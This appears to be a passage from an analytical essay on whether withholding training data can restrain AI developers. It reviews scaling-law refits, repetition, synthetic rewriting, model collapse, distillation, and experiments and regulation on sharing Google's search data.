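These answers are sensitive to the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original training runs from the colours of a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters at this scale, and that the fitting software had stopped before reaching the best fit. The refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The table repeats the example with all three sets.

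| | 2022 constants as published | 2022 constants unrounded | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% withheld: model size needed | +14% | +12% | +7% |
| 8% withheld: training compute needed | +5% | +3% | −2% |
| Half withheld: model size needed | 4.3 times | 3.3 times | 1.9 times |
| Half withheld: training compute needed | 2.1 times | 1.7 times | 0.97 times |
| Share beyond which no model size is enough | 79% | 83% | 91% |

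Losing data could make training cheaper in this example because the model uses almost 38 tokens per parameter, while under the refitted constants a developer gets the lowest error for its compute with around 20. A larger model trained on less text would have reached the same error with less compute. Developers often choose the smaller model anyway because it is cheaper to run. Losing data would therefore raise their running costs, since a model 1.9 times as large costs roughly 1.9 times as much for every word it produces.

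Losing 8 percent is trivial under any of these constants, while the effect of losing half ranges from nothing to a doubling of the training compute needed, plus a larger bill for running the model. Even that range may be too narrow, because Besiroglu and colleagues give B a standard error of 1,293, more than half its value. Quite different constants can also fit the same training runs about equally well, a problem that *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the Rashomon effect. The example also applies the formula far beyond the original models, the largest of which had only about 16 billion parameters.

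The limit at about four fifths deserves even more caution, because nobody has observed it. It follows from the formula, which has a separate term for limited data that increasing model size can't reduce. The formula also assumes that the developer trains on each token once and can't find or make more, but developers can get around this in several ways, including repeating text and producing synthetic data.

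Within those assumptions, the formula implies an elasticity of substitution between model size and data of roughly 0.75, which makes them mild complements. As in the earlier example with complements, a shortage hits the larger developer harder. Suppose a small developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens. With the published constants, losing half the data raises both developers' error by 0.018, so the gap between them doesn't change. The small developer can recover by making its model 38 percent larger, while the large one needs a model 4.3 times the size. The gap narrows only if the large developer can't or won't pay for the larger model.

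### Common data and rare data

The scaling law weights all tokens equally. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that this is a fair approximation for news and a worse one for medicine. Here, data is common if the developer can still get the same information elsewhere, and rare otherwise.

Holders of common data have very little power on their own. Removing more than a thousand news publishers from a training collection had no measurable effect on a small model, because other people's pages repeated the facts. This parallels Acemoglu and colleagues' finding that one person's refusal to share data achieves little when other people's data reveals the same things. To hurt a developer through volume alone, holders would have to withhold at least half of all usable text, and perhaps more than four fifths. Opt-outs remove far less than that. A law that required permission in advance might remove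 enough, judging by how little of the web carries an open licence, but it would also leave newcomers with very little to train on.

Holders of rare data need fewer allies to weaken a model by withholding their data, but they can weaken it only in a narrow area. Excluding the blocked medical sites lowered scores on medical questions by about two points and had no visible effect elsewhere. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a similar loss for a model that draws conclusions from research articles. Restricting its final training to permissively licensed articles removed 46 percent of the articles and lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 2.1. Neither experiment involved data that existed in only one place, such as a hospital's unpublished records, and withholding such data could cause a much greater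 loss.

Whether data is rare also depends on what else the developer may use. Chatty blog posts about cooking and football are very common on the web, but the Common Pile's licence rules made them scarce, and Comma scored worse on everyday situations as a result. A restriction on a whole kind of writing can therefore make common data rare, which a single publisher's refusal cannot do.

The withholding measured so far therefore does little to reduce a frontier developer's general lead over its rivals. Withholding matters more in particular fields. A group of hospitals that holds nearly all the scans of a rare disease could probably keep a developer from building a good diagnostic model for it, or could sell access to the scans to only one developer. Withholding the scans would not slow the developer's progress in programming.

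## Training experiments: whether compute and synthetic data fill the gap

Developers that lose text can try to work around the limits in the scaling law by training on the same text several times, combining several models, having a model rewrite text they already own, training a model on problems that a computer can mark, or copying what a rival's model has learned. Most of these methods use extra compute in place of extra text, so they bear on how well compute substitutes for data, a question that economic theory leaves open.

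### Training on the same text again

The cheapest response to missing text is to go through the remaining text more than once. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much this helps. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for between 1 and 16 passes over the same text. For each run, they worked out how much fresh text would have given the same error in a single pass. If the run has U different tokens and D tokens in total, counting repeats, and U* fresh tokens would have done equally well, then a repeated token is worth

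(U* − U) / (D − U)

of a fresh one. With two passes the answer was between 0.87 and 1.02, so reading a text a second time is nearly as good as reading a new one. The average value of a repeated token then falls with every further pass. It drops to half after four or five passes for a model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for a model trained on 300.

In the earlier example of a developer with a 400-billion-parameter model and 15 trillion tokens, if data holders withhold half the text, the developer can train on the other half twice. Even if a repeated token is worth only 0.87 of a fresh one, the model's error rises by less than 0.002, compared with 0.018 without repetition, and training costs no more than planned.

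Suppose instead that holders withhold 79 percent of the data. The published scaling law implies that no model is then large enough to make up for what is missing. The developer would need almost five passes over the remaining data. By Chai and Xiong's measurements, a repeated token should still be worth at least half a fresh one, and a model about 2.6 times as large would make up the rest. The 2.6 is only a rough guide, because it extends their results to a model a thousand times bigger than any in their main experiment. Still, the apparent limit at 79 percent depends on an assumption that developers needn't follow.

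Repeating data eventually stops helping. A model that sees the same passages too often starts to memorise them instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text (overfitting). Chai and Xiong predict that, with 500 million different tokens, error is lowest for a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes. Beyond that point, extra compute makes the model worse, whether the developer uses it for a larger model or for more passes. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise finds that each further pass does more damage than the last, and that the damage is greater for large models. So with ordinary training methods, a fixed stock of text limits how much compute a developer can use productively.

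### What unlimited compute can do

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tried to raise that limit. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, about 150 million words, but did not restrict compute. Repeating the text and enlarging the model in the ordinary way soon led to overfitting, so they made two changes.

The first was much stronger regularisation, which here meant repeatedly pulling the strengths of a model's connections towards zero during training. This makes it harder for the model to memorise individual passages. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed a pull about 30 times stronger than developers normally use. With that setting, performance kept improving as models got larger.

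The second change was to train an ensemble, a group of models that learn from the same text but start from different random settings and read the text in different orders. Each model picks up slightly different patterns, and averaging the models' predictions combines those patterns.

| Method | Trained or extrapolated | Data that ordinary training would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| One regularised model with 1.4 billion parameters | Trained | 2.09 times as much |
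| One infinitely large regularised model | Extrapolated | 2.29 times as much |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | Trained | 3.75 times as much |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | Extrapolated | 5.17 times as much |

The last figure comes from fitting a curve to the models that Kim and colleagues trained and extrapolating it to infinity. The 3.75 figure is more reliable, and it implies that a developer could lose 73 percent of its text and still match the result of ordinary training on all of it. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains, which they expect to persist with more text.

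But this method takes more than 10,000 times the usual amount of compute. The five models have 7 billion parameters in total and are trained with about 16 passes over the text. A developer following the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would train a model of only 10 million parameters on this much text, in one pass. Using this method on 7.5 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10^29 operations, hundreds or thousands of times more than the largest training runs of 2025, so no developer can replace half the web this way at present.

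With only a small, specialised collection, though, a developer can use extra compute to make up for missing data. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model from Meta on mathematical web pages. Eight copies trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, with their predictions averaged, scored 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. A single copy trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. The comparison favours the eight copies, because the single copy used an earlier project's settings, and better settings alone had already improved results a lot on the small collection. Still, withholding most of a specialised collection may achieve little if the developer keeps a representative sample and already has a model with basic ability in the subject.

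### Rewriting the text

A developer can also have a language model rewrite each document, for instance as an encyclopaedia article or a list of questions and answers, and then train a new model on both the original and the rewrites. The rewrites present the same facts in different words and a different order, so memorising any one passage helps the new model less.

Developers already train models on synthetic data at a very large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens made for one American model, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web pages. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that about 10 trillion of its models' training tokens are synthetic. Neither project trained a second large model without the synthetic text for comparison, so they show that the method is practical but not how much it helps.

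Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, measured the benefit and counted the cost of the rewriting. They extended the scaling law to

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

where

- R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and T is the stock of human-written text;
- E(R) replaces the fixed error E, because training on rewrites changes how well the model can ever predict ordinary text;
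- F is a penalty that applies only when the developer has to repeat human-written text.

The compute budget is 6ND + 4MRD, where M is the number of parameters in the rewriting model. Each rewritten token uses compute that could have gone into a larger model or more text.

Roberts and colleagues first assumed that human text was plentiful and used rewrites from SmolLM2, a small public model with 1.7 billion parameters. The best share of rewrites in the training data rose with compute, from under 10 percent at 3 × 10^18 operations to a predicted 32 percent at 10^22. They tested the prediction by training a 22-billion-parameter model with 10^22 operations. Its error was within 1.1 percent of the forecast, and the three other shares they tried did worse. At this size, producing the rewrites adds less than 2 percent to the compute needed for training.

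The new model predicted text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 kinds of text, which matters because it means a developer isn't stuck at the level of the model that writes its synthetic data. However, a model trained without any rewrites also beat SmolLM2 on 6 of the 16, so the rewrites account for only four of the wins. SmolLM2 also remained slightly ahead on average, at 0.972 bits per byte to 0.983. (Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

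The error fell most on computer code, from 1.106 to 0.694. SmolLM2 had been trained on a lot of code, while the human text in this experiment contained little, so much of the gain probably came from knowledge SmolLM2 already had. If data holders had kept their text from everyone, SmolLM2 wouldn't have had that knowledge. Roberts and colleagues also leave out the compute used to train SmolLM2, which was about ten times that of their own largest run.

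Roberts and colleagues' data-limited experiment comes closer to that situation. They kept only 5 billion tokens of educational web pages, and for each model they trained a rewriter of the same size on those pages alone. A newly pretrained model can't follow instructions, so they showed the rewriter 1,000 examples written by GLM-5.2, a stronger Chinese model. The examples totalled 7 million tokens, too few to teach it much about the world. The rewriter then turned the pages into mathematical explanations, question lists, tables and tutorials.

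Roberts and colleagues compared training on a mixture of original and rewritten web pages with repeating the originals, using the same total compute. The 3-billion-parameter model got worse when they repeated the originals for more than three passes. With rewrites, it kept improving beyond the best result from repetition, and the best share of rewrites rose from 13 percent with the smallest compute budget to 71 percent with the largest. The mixtures did better than repetition at every model size. So a model can learn more from a fixed body of text when the text is rewritten by a weaker model that has seen almost nothing else. On general question-answering, though, repetition was better until the budget passed six times the compute needed for a single pass. The rewrites also helped less when they started from a different collection of web pages.

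This experiment sets rewriting against repetition, but a developer that has lost data wants to know how rewriting compares with having the missing text. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, make that comparison with a method called SynPro. It works in a loop:

1. Train the model on the original text and a first set of rewrites until it stops improving.
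2. Adjust the rewriter by rewarding it for well-written text, for staying faithful to the source, and for covering what the model hasn't yet learned.
3. Have the improved rewriter produce a new set, add it to the earlier text, and return to the first step.

Three rounds were usually enough. In the main experiments, each model had a tenth of the human text that the standard recipe calls for. The scores below are averages over nine tests of knowledge and common sense.

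| Model size (parameters) | Human text available (tokens) | Repetition | SynPro | Training on fresh text instead | Fresh tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% | 48 billion |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 57 billion |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% | 70 billion |

For the two larger models, training with SynPro worked slightly better than training on 17 to 26 times as much human text. Yu and Xiong estimate that SynPro extracts 3.4 to 5.2 times as much from the available text as repeating it does.

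Two things make these strong results look better than they are. First, SynPro turns many documents into questions and answers, which resemble the tests. Second, the 1.1-billion-parameter model gained most on multiple-choice questions about common sense and science, but did worse than the model trained on fresh text on five of the nine tests. It trailed that model by more than three points at choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday description, where Kandpal and colleagues' Comma models were also weak.

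The other problem is that the rewriter could have reintroduced the withheld knowledge, because Yu and Xiong started from a public model already trained on a far larger collection of text. To prevent this, they rewarded the rewriter for staying faithful to its source. In a check on 1,000 documents, 96 percent of SynPro's question-and-answer versions were faithful, compared with 35 percent from the unadjusted rewriter. Removing the reward also made the model trained on the rewritten text worse, when it should have helped if outside knowledge were the main source of the gain. Outside knowledge therefore probably explains only part of the result, but no experiment has yet run SynPro with a rewriter trained only on the permitted text.

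*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains. Rewriting each document 32 times had the same effect as training on 1.48 times as much data, and more rewrites would probably have added little. Inserting a model's explanations of how each passage leads to the next raised this to 1.80 times. This study also relied on a model trained on much more text to write the synthetic data.

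Unlike a giant ensemble, rewriting doesn't obviously favour the developer with the most compute. It takes little compute, and small public models do it well. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found that rewrites by a 70-billion-parameter model were no more useful than rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter one. A small developer that loses access to text can recover much of the text's value by rewriting, just as a large one can.

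### Synthetic text without a source

The same study by Kang and colleagues shows that synthetic text is more useful when it is based on real documents. They trained more than a thousand models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. At the larger data sizes, models trained on one-third rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary web pages reached a given error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on ordinary pages. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training on ordinary ones. Training only on textbook chapters that a model wrote from a few keywords gave notably worse results, and mixing in too many of these chapters also hurt performance.

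Kang and colleagues put the best share of rewrites at about 30 percent. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found the best results with 60 to 80 percent synthetic text, so the best share depends on the source and the style of rewriting. It also found that original web pages remained essential for common sense and variety of language.

Some researchers fear that training on synthetic text could make models worse, not just improve them very little. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for several generations. The later models predicted real articles less well than the first one did. They called this model collapse.

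When models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions an unusual disease, and a perfect model writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, a model trained only on those documents can't learn about it, and neither can later models trained on its output. Common facts survive much longer, so the average quality of the text can look fine even as rare facts are lost.

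Model collapse would help those who hope to restrain developers by withholding data, but it requires each generation to throw away the original text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of it, the damage was minor. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the difference with short children's stories. Error rose when each generation's stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that adding data in this way keeps the error below a fixed limit however many generations follow. In a similar test with pictures of faces, adding new pictures to the old only slowed the decline, and the generated faces gradually lost details such as glasses.

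*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that model collapse persists even when real data is mixed with synthetic data. But its comparison holds the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. A developer short of text would instead add synthetic text to all the text it already has. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) shows that, in a simple statistical setting, any constant share of real data is enough to prevent collapse, although learning becomes slow when that share is tiny.

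Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows without limit. They consider the catastrophic versions unlikely, because developers keep their old data and go on collecting more, but they take the loss of rare material seriously. That seems right, so refusals are unlikely to set off a general collapse at a developer with a large archive. But the archive can't contain anything that people write after they start refusing, and synthetic text is worst at supplying the uncommon material that a specialised publisher holds.

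### Answers that a computer can check

Rewriting needs a human document to start from, but in mathematics and programming a developer can get useful training data from little more than a list of problems. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and a program checks them by comparing the final number with the known answer, running the code on test cases, or verifying every step of a formal proof. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts, and the improved model moves on to harder problems. The successful attempts are new data that publishers can't withhold, and a developer with more compute can produce more of them.

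*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that when post-training uses long worked solutions, repeating a small set improves a model more than adding new examples does. This is the opposite of the usual advice for pretraining. Worked solutions may not need to be checked at every stage of training. Almost 17 percent of the pretraining text for *K2-Horizon* consists of unverified worked solutions. Its developers kept the ones with wrong answers because most of the steps in a failed solution are still valid.

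In 2026, AI systems solved a series of famous open problems in mathematics, and computers have checked many of the proofs. No person had found these proofs before, so a model's ability in such a field isn't capped by what people have already worked out, and mathematicians could not have prevented the results by withholding solutions.

The results don't show that a model can be trained without human data. AlphaZero needed only the rules of chess, but the systems that solved these problems are language models, which learned mathematical language, definitions and methods of proof from human writing. The proof checkers also depend on large libraries of definitions and theorems, most of which mathematicians wrote by hand. Once a model has learned enough from human text to make sensible attempts, automatic checking lets its developer go far beyond that text.

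Attempts to replace human text with artificial data have so far gone badly. Several research groups have begun a model's training on artificial patterns, such as correctly nested brackets or grids of cells that change according to a hidden rule, to try to teach it general skills before it sees any language. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with only 100 million tokens of real text. At equal compute, repeating the real text led to better language prediction than using any of the artificial data tested. Adding artificial training without reducing the normal training helped a little with 50 million or 100 million tokens of real text, but the benefit was gone by a billion.

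Automatic checking also works only for questions with a reliable test. A program can check whether a proof is valid, but checking whether a treatment helped a particular patient requires a record of what happened to that patient. If test cases miss an error, training will reward code that passes the tests but fails in use.

### Learning from a rival's model

A developer that lacks data can use distillation to learn from a model whose developer has the data. It sends many requests to this stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. The student learns much of what the teacher learned without seeing the teacher's training data.

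Kim and colleagues distilled their own ensemble of eight models into one. They had the eight models write text together, then trained a new model on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model and took an eighth of the compute to run. Training a new model on text from just one model of the same size also lowered the error, provided the training data still included the real text.

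Distillation between companies can take very little compute. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a way to train small language models entirely on synthetic text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the examples used to train several helper models, which then produced the training text. The examples for one helper took only 7,267 requests to Gemini. Producing the final text took about 6,100 hours on a single advanced chip, roughly a 160th of the compute Meta used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The method depended on Gemini, in which Google had invested far more.

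Distillation makes it hard to keep the benefit of exclusive data. If a publisher licenses its archive to only one developer, rivals without access to the archive can still question the model that learned from it and train their own models on the answers. Distillation therefore tends to reduce the leading developer's advantage over its rivals, and a leading state's advantage over other states. It also makes refusing to share data less effective, because once any one developer has a dataset, the rest can gain part of its benefit.

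The leader can try to prevent distillation by forbidding it in its terms of service, closing suspicious accounts, hiding the model's reasoning, or keeping its best model for internal use. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale in breach of those terms. Their complaint resembles that of publishers whose writing AI companies had used without asking. They also face a similar practical difficulty, because a company that sells answers to millions of customers can't easily tell which of them are using the answers to train a model.

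Distillation also depends on having a teacher model. It can help a follower catch up, but the leader has no better model to copy, so it still has to get new knowledge from data or from its own experiments. A student model also learns only what the teacher's answers contain. Training on answers to a few thousand questions may teach it to write good explanations without transferring most of the teacher's knowledge of tax law or rare diseases.

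### Facts that nobody has published

All these methods rearrange or extend information already in the text, the problems or another model. None of them can produce a fact about the world that is missing from all three.

Suppose a drug damages the liver of one patient in 2,000, and only one hospital group's records show it. The published trials were too small to reveal the problem. A developer without those records could train a model on the trial reports ten times, rewrite them in many styles, and generate a million realistic patient records from them. The synthetic records would not show the liver damage, because the model that generated them was trained on no evidence of it. Using a rival's model wouldn't help either, unless it had been trained on the hospital group's records.

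A factory's maintenance logs are similar. A physics-based simulation can generate useful data about how bearings wear out in general, but it can't show that the bearings in one plant fail early because of a vibration nobody has modelled. For such data, compute and records are close to perfect complements, so a holder who refuses to share the records limits what AI developers can learn for as long as the facts stay private. Once the hospital publishes its finding, a single article is enough to make it available to them, and other websites will soon repeat it.

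A government that wants to watch its own people faces the same limit. A model can generate any number of plausible journeys through a city, but none of them shows where a particular dissident went last night. Better training methods won't make up for phone or travel records the government can't get.

Developers can also collect new facts themselves instead of waiting for a hospital or factory to cooperate. They can pay for clinical studies, put sensors in machines, or learn from what customers tell their products. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human interactions with AI systems to become more valuable as synthetic text fills the web. Those records belong mostly to the companies that already have the most users. A shortage of real data could therefore strengthen either a leading developer or a hospital, depending on which has the facts that the other needs.

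## Experiments in web search: giving a rival the leader's data

Search engines collected records of how people use them long before chatbots existed. Google handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches, and each search adds to its record of what people typed, which results they saw and what they clicked. Google uses that record to rank later results. If this feedback loop explains its dominance, giving rivals the same records should help them catch up, and a small rival should gain more than a large one.

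### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied why Americans on desktop computers use Google instead of Microsoft's Bing. In spring 2024, 2,354 people from an online survey panel installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. After drop-outs and checks, 1,461 remained for the analysis. Almost all of them used Google at the start, and the researchers assigned these Google users at random to four groups:

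- The control group got instructions for changing browser bookmarks, which had nothing to do with search.
- The active choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and got help setting it.
- The default change group could earn $10 by using Bing for two days. Nobody reminded them to switch back afterwards.
- The switch bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to choose a default.

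In the active choice group, where people chose without first trying Bing, only 1.2 percent picked it. In the switch bonus group, 58 percent of those offered $10 switched, and a third of them kept Bing when the payments ended. That is about 19 percent of everyone offered $10. In an exit survey, two thirds of those who kept Bing said it was better than they expected.

In the default change group, 81 percent took the money. Two months later, Bing still had a 46 percent share among them. Of those who kept using Bing, 38 percent said they preferred it, and 42 percent had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered.

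The researchers also tested how much the quality of results matters. For some people in the switch bonus group, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each Bing page. These people rated Bing's results as less relevant, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 2, so the true effect could be moderate or zero.

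### What Google's records would add to Bing

Microsoft gave the researchers logs for 43,991 search terms that nobody had typed into Bing in the previous year. The researchers followed each term for a year to see whether users clicked the top result more often as Bing gathered more searches for it. Clicks can also change for unrelated reasons, such as when the first people to search for a news event want to read about it and later ones only want to check a date. So the researchers counted only changes in clicks that came from Bing putting a different page at the top.

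They found that each doubling of past searches for a term adds roughly half a percentage point to the click-through rate, the share of searches that lead to a click on the top result. Extending this to all of Bing's searches, they estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

Allcott and colleagues then combined the logs with the experiment to simulate the American desktop market:

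| Change | Google's share | Gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | |
| Google shares its data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Chrome users choose a search engine at installation | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Every browser starts with Bing | 50.0% | −$72.91 |
| Every browser starts with Bing, and users choose after two weeks | 74.2% | +$0.06 |
| Everyone pays attention, switches without effort and knows how good both engines are | 75.7% | +$5.92 |
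| The same, and Google shares its data | 75.6% | +$5.94 |

Bing's market share would rise from 11 to 24 percent if people chose a search engine only by informed preference. Sharing Google's data with Bing would add almost nothing to that, because the data would improve Bing's results only slightly, users respond weakly to better results, and people who never open Bing can't notice the improvement.

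Allcott and colleagues call the data-sharing analysis more speculative than the rest of their work because it depends on strong assumptions. They measured new search terms and had to extrapolate to popular ones. They also assumed that more data affects clicks only by changing which results Bing shows and in what order. Their estimate of how users respond to quality is imprecise, but data sharing has only a minor effect even if they use the largest response consistent with their experiment. The participants were younger and better educated than American adults, and none of the results cover phones.

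Three of the five researchers previously worked at Microsoft Research. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, has consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funds. The results don't clearly favour either company. Google has long argued that extra data brings little benefit, while Microsoft gains from the finding that many people would like Bing if they tried it.

### When the rival is small

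Bing is a poor stand-in for a small search engine, because it already has an enormous number of searches to learn from. Klein and colleagues, in *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, worked with Cliqz, a German search engine with far fewer users. They ran their experiment on 27 April 2020, two days before Cliqz announced it was closing.

Cliqz counted how often people who typed a given query clicked a given page. Klein and colleagues drew 5,000 queries, from very popular ones to ones that appeared only once in a week. Cliqz then produced results for each query at 12 levels of data, from its full set of past searches down to 0.1 percent of it. For a sample of 493 queries, research assistants and online workers in Germany rated the results from 1 to 7 without knowing which search engine had produced them.

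With little data, Cliqz often found no results. In the table, rare queries are those outside the most popular 5 percent of distinct queries. The sample had about 300 rare queries and about 200 common ones.

| Share of Cliqz's data used | Common queries with no results | Rare queries with no results |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 15 |
| 50% | 1 | 27 |
| 20% | 6 | 36 |
| 10% | 10 | 54 |
| 1% | 55 | 195 |

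With 1 percent of its data, Cliqz returned results for nearly three quarters of the common queries but only about a third of the rare ones. Google and Bing returned results for every query. Even a small search engine gets thousands of searches for the weather, which soon provide enough data to identify the page people want, but it may never have had a search for a particular error code on an old boiler.

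These results fit better with the Bing logs than they first appear to. Cliqz could answer 186 more of the sampled queries when it went from 1 to 10 percent of its data, but only 48 more when it went from 10 to 100 percent. Bing has far more data, which puts it much further along the same kind of curve. Farboodi and Veldkamp's theory predicts this pattern of diminishing returns.

The experiment probably exaggerates the damage to rare queries, however. To simulate having less data, Klein and colleagues multiplied each click count by the share of data kept and rounded down, so a page clicked once dropped to zero even when they kept 90 percent. If Cliqz had lost a random tenth of its data, about nine tenths of those single clicks would have survived. Cliqz also didn't retrain its ranking software for the smaller datasets, whereas a company with less data would.

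Rare queries, those that people type fewer than 100 times a year, make up 38.7 percent of searches on Bing. A small search engine that handles only common queries well would therefore disappoint its users several times a day, and they would probably go back to Google.

Cliqz had also found a way to learn from larger search engines without their permission. Its browser and a Firefox extension sent it anonymised records of people's searches and clicks on any search engine, including Google. Because data is non-rival, users could give Cliqz a copy of information that Google also had. But Cliqz could only learn from people who had installed its software, so it still needed users before it could get data.

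### Borrowing the leader's suggestions

A newcomer can also ask the leader for finished answers instead of raw records. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a large Chinese technology company that was new to search. The company's app suggested ways to complete a query as people typed, a feature with about 100 million monthly users. Some suggestions came from the company's own data and others from the autocomplete service of China's leading search engine. For 108 days, the company removed the leader's suggestions for a randomly selected portion of 2.3 million users and kept them for the rest.

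Without the leader's suggestions, users clicked on suggestions 4.6 percent less often. The effect on search results was smaller. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent drop in clicks on suggestions reduces clicks on the top search result by 1.85 percent, so losing the leader's help reduced the company's top-result clicks by less than 1 percent. *The Value of External Data for Digital Platforms* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2023), an earlier draft of the study, found that the loss hurt both mainstream and niche topics.

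The loss fell from 8 or 9 percent in the first three weeks of the experiment to about 4 percent in the last few. Lei and colleagues think the company's own suggestions improved as it gathered more searches. When the leader's suggestions fill the list, users click on those, and the company learns less about how good its own are. A newcomer that relies on the leader's output may therefore build up its own data more slowly.

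A large company with its own app can probably recover from losing access much faster than a start-up. The leader also decides whether to offer such a service. Google, for example, restricted outside use of its autocomplete service in 2015.

### The American order

In 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Judge Amit Mehta ordered remedies in September 2025. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, they include making search data available to rivals at the marginal cost of providing it. But Mehta let Google keep paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. Google was spending about $26 billion a year on such deals.

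If Allcott and colleagues are right, the court imposed the weaker remedy, data sharing, and rejected the stronger one, a ban on Google's payments for default positions. They expect a ban would let Bing buy most of those positions, which cuts Google's share by 39 percentage points in their simulation. Many people would then end up using a search engine they like less, so Judge Mehta's choice isn't obviously a mistake. Showing people a choice screen after they had used Bing for two weeks would avoid most of that harm.

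Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that federal enforcers want the appeals court to overturn the decision that allows the payments. The states that sued alongside them argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole monopoly verdict thrown out, and both sides have asked the court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026. The two sides are still arguing before the trial court about how to carry out the remedies, and Google complains that the government's proposals go beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

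### The European rules

The EU has had a similar requirement for longer. Its Digital Markets Act, a law on very large platforms, has required Google since March 2024 to give rival search engines anonymised data on what users search for, see and click.

Google first offered a dataset that included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words. This removed between 90 and 100 percent of distinct queries, according to Google's own figures. The data was on average four and a half months old when it arrived, and the full European file cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million a quarter. PPC Land reports that only one company signed up, and it had bought only a small sample.

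This offer left out the most valuable records. The Cliqz experiment suggests that a small search engine most needs data on rare queries, but these are also the queries most likely to identify the people who typed them.

In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, specified how Google must comply. Google must split each query into pieces, such as words, names and addresses, and keep the query if more than 50 signed-in users have typed each piece. "Vegan bakery open late in Leuven" may therefore pass even if only one person has ever typed the whole query. This removes 10 to 20 percent of distinct queries. Google must also remove unusually long queries and hide details such as exact times and locations.

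Recipients will get the data in daily batches, possibly as little as a week old, at a price based on Google's costs. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, they must pass independent audits, keep the data separate from their other data and must not try to identify anyone.

Developers of AI chatbots that search the web can qualify for Google's data. The Commission decided that the part of a chatbot that finds web pages does the same job as any other search engine, rejecting Google's argument that chatbots are virtual assistants, not search engines. The developer must still meet the general conditions, including having at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either having offered search there for two years or, if it is a newer company, having more than €50 million in investment. It may use Google's data to improve how its chatbot finds and ranks web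 pages, but not to train the general-purpose model that writes the answers.

Google must share data from the AI-written answers in its search results, including the first query of each session in AI Mode, its conversational search feature. The Commission has left data from Gemini, Google's main chatbot, for further talks.

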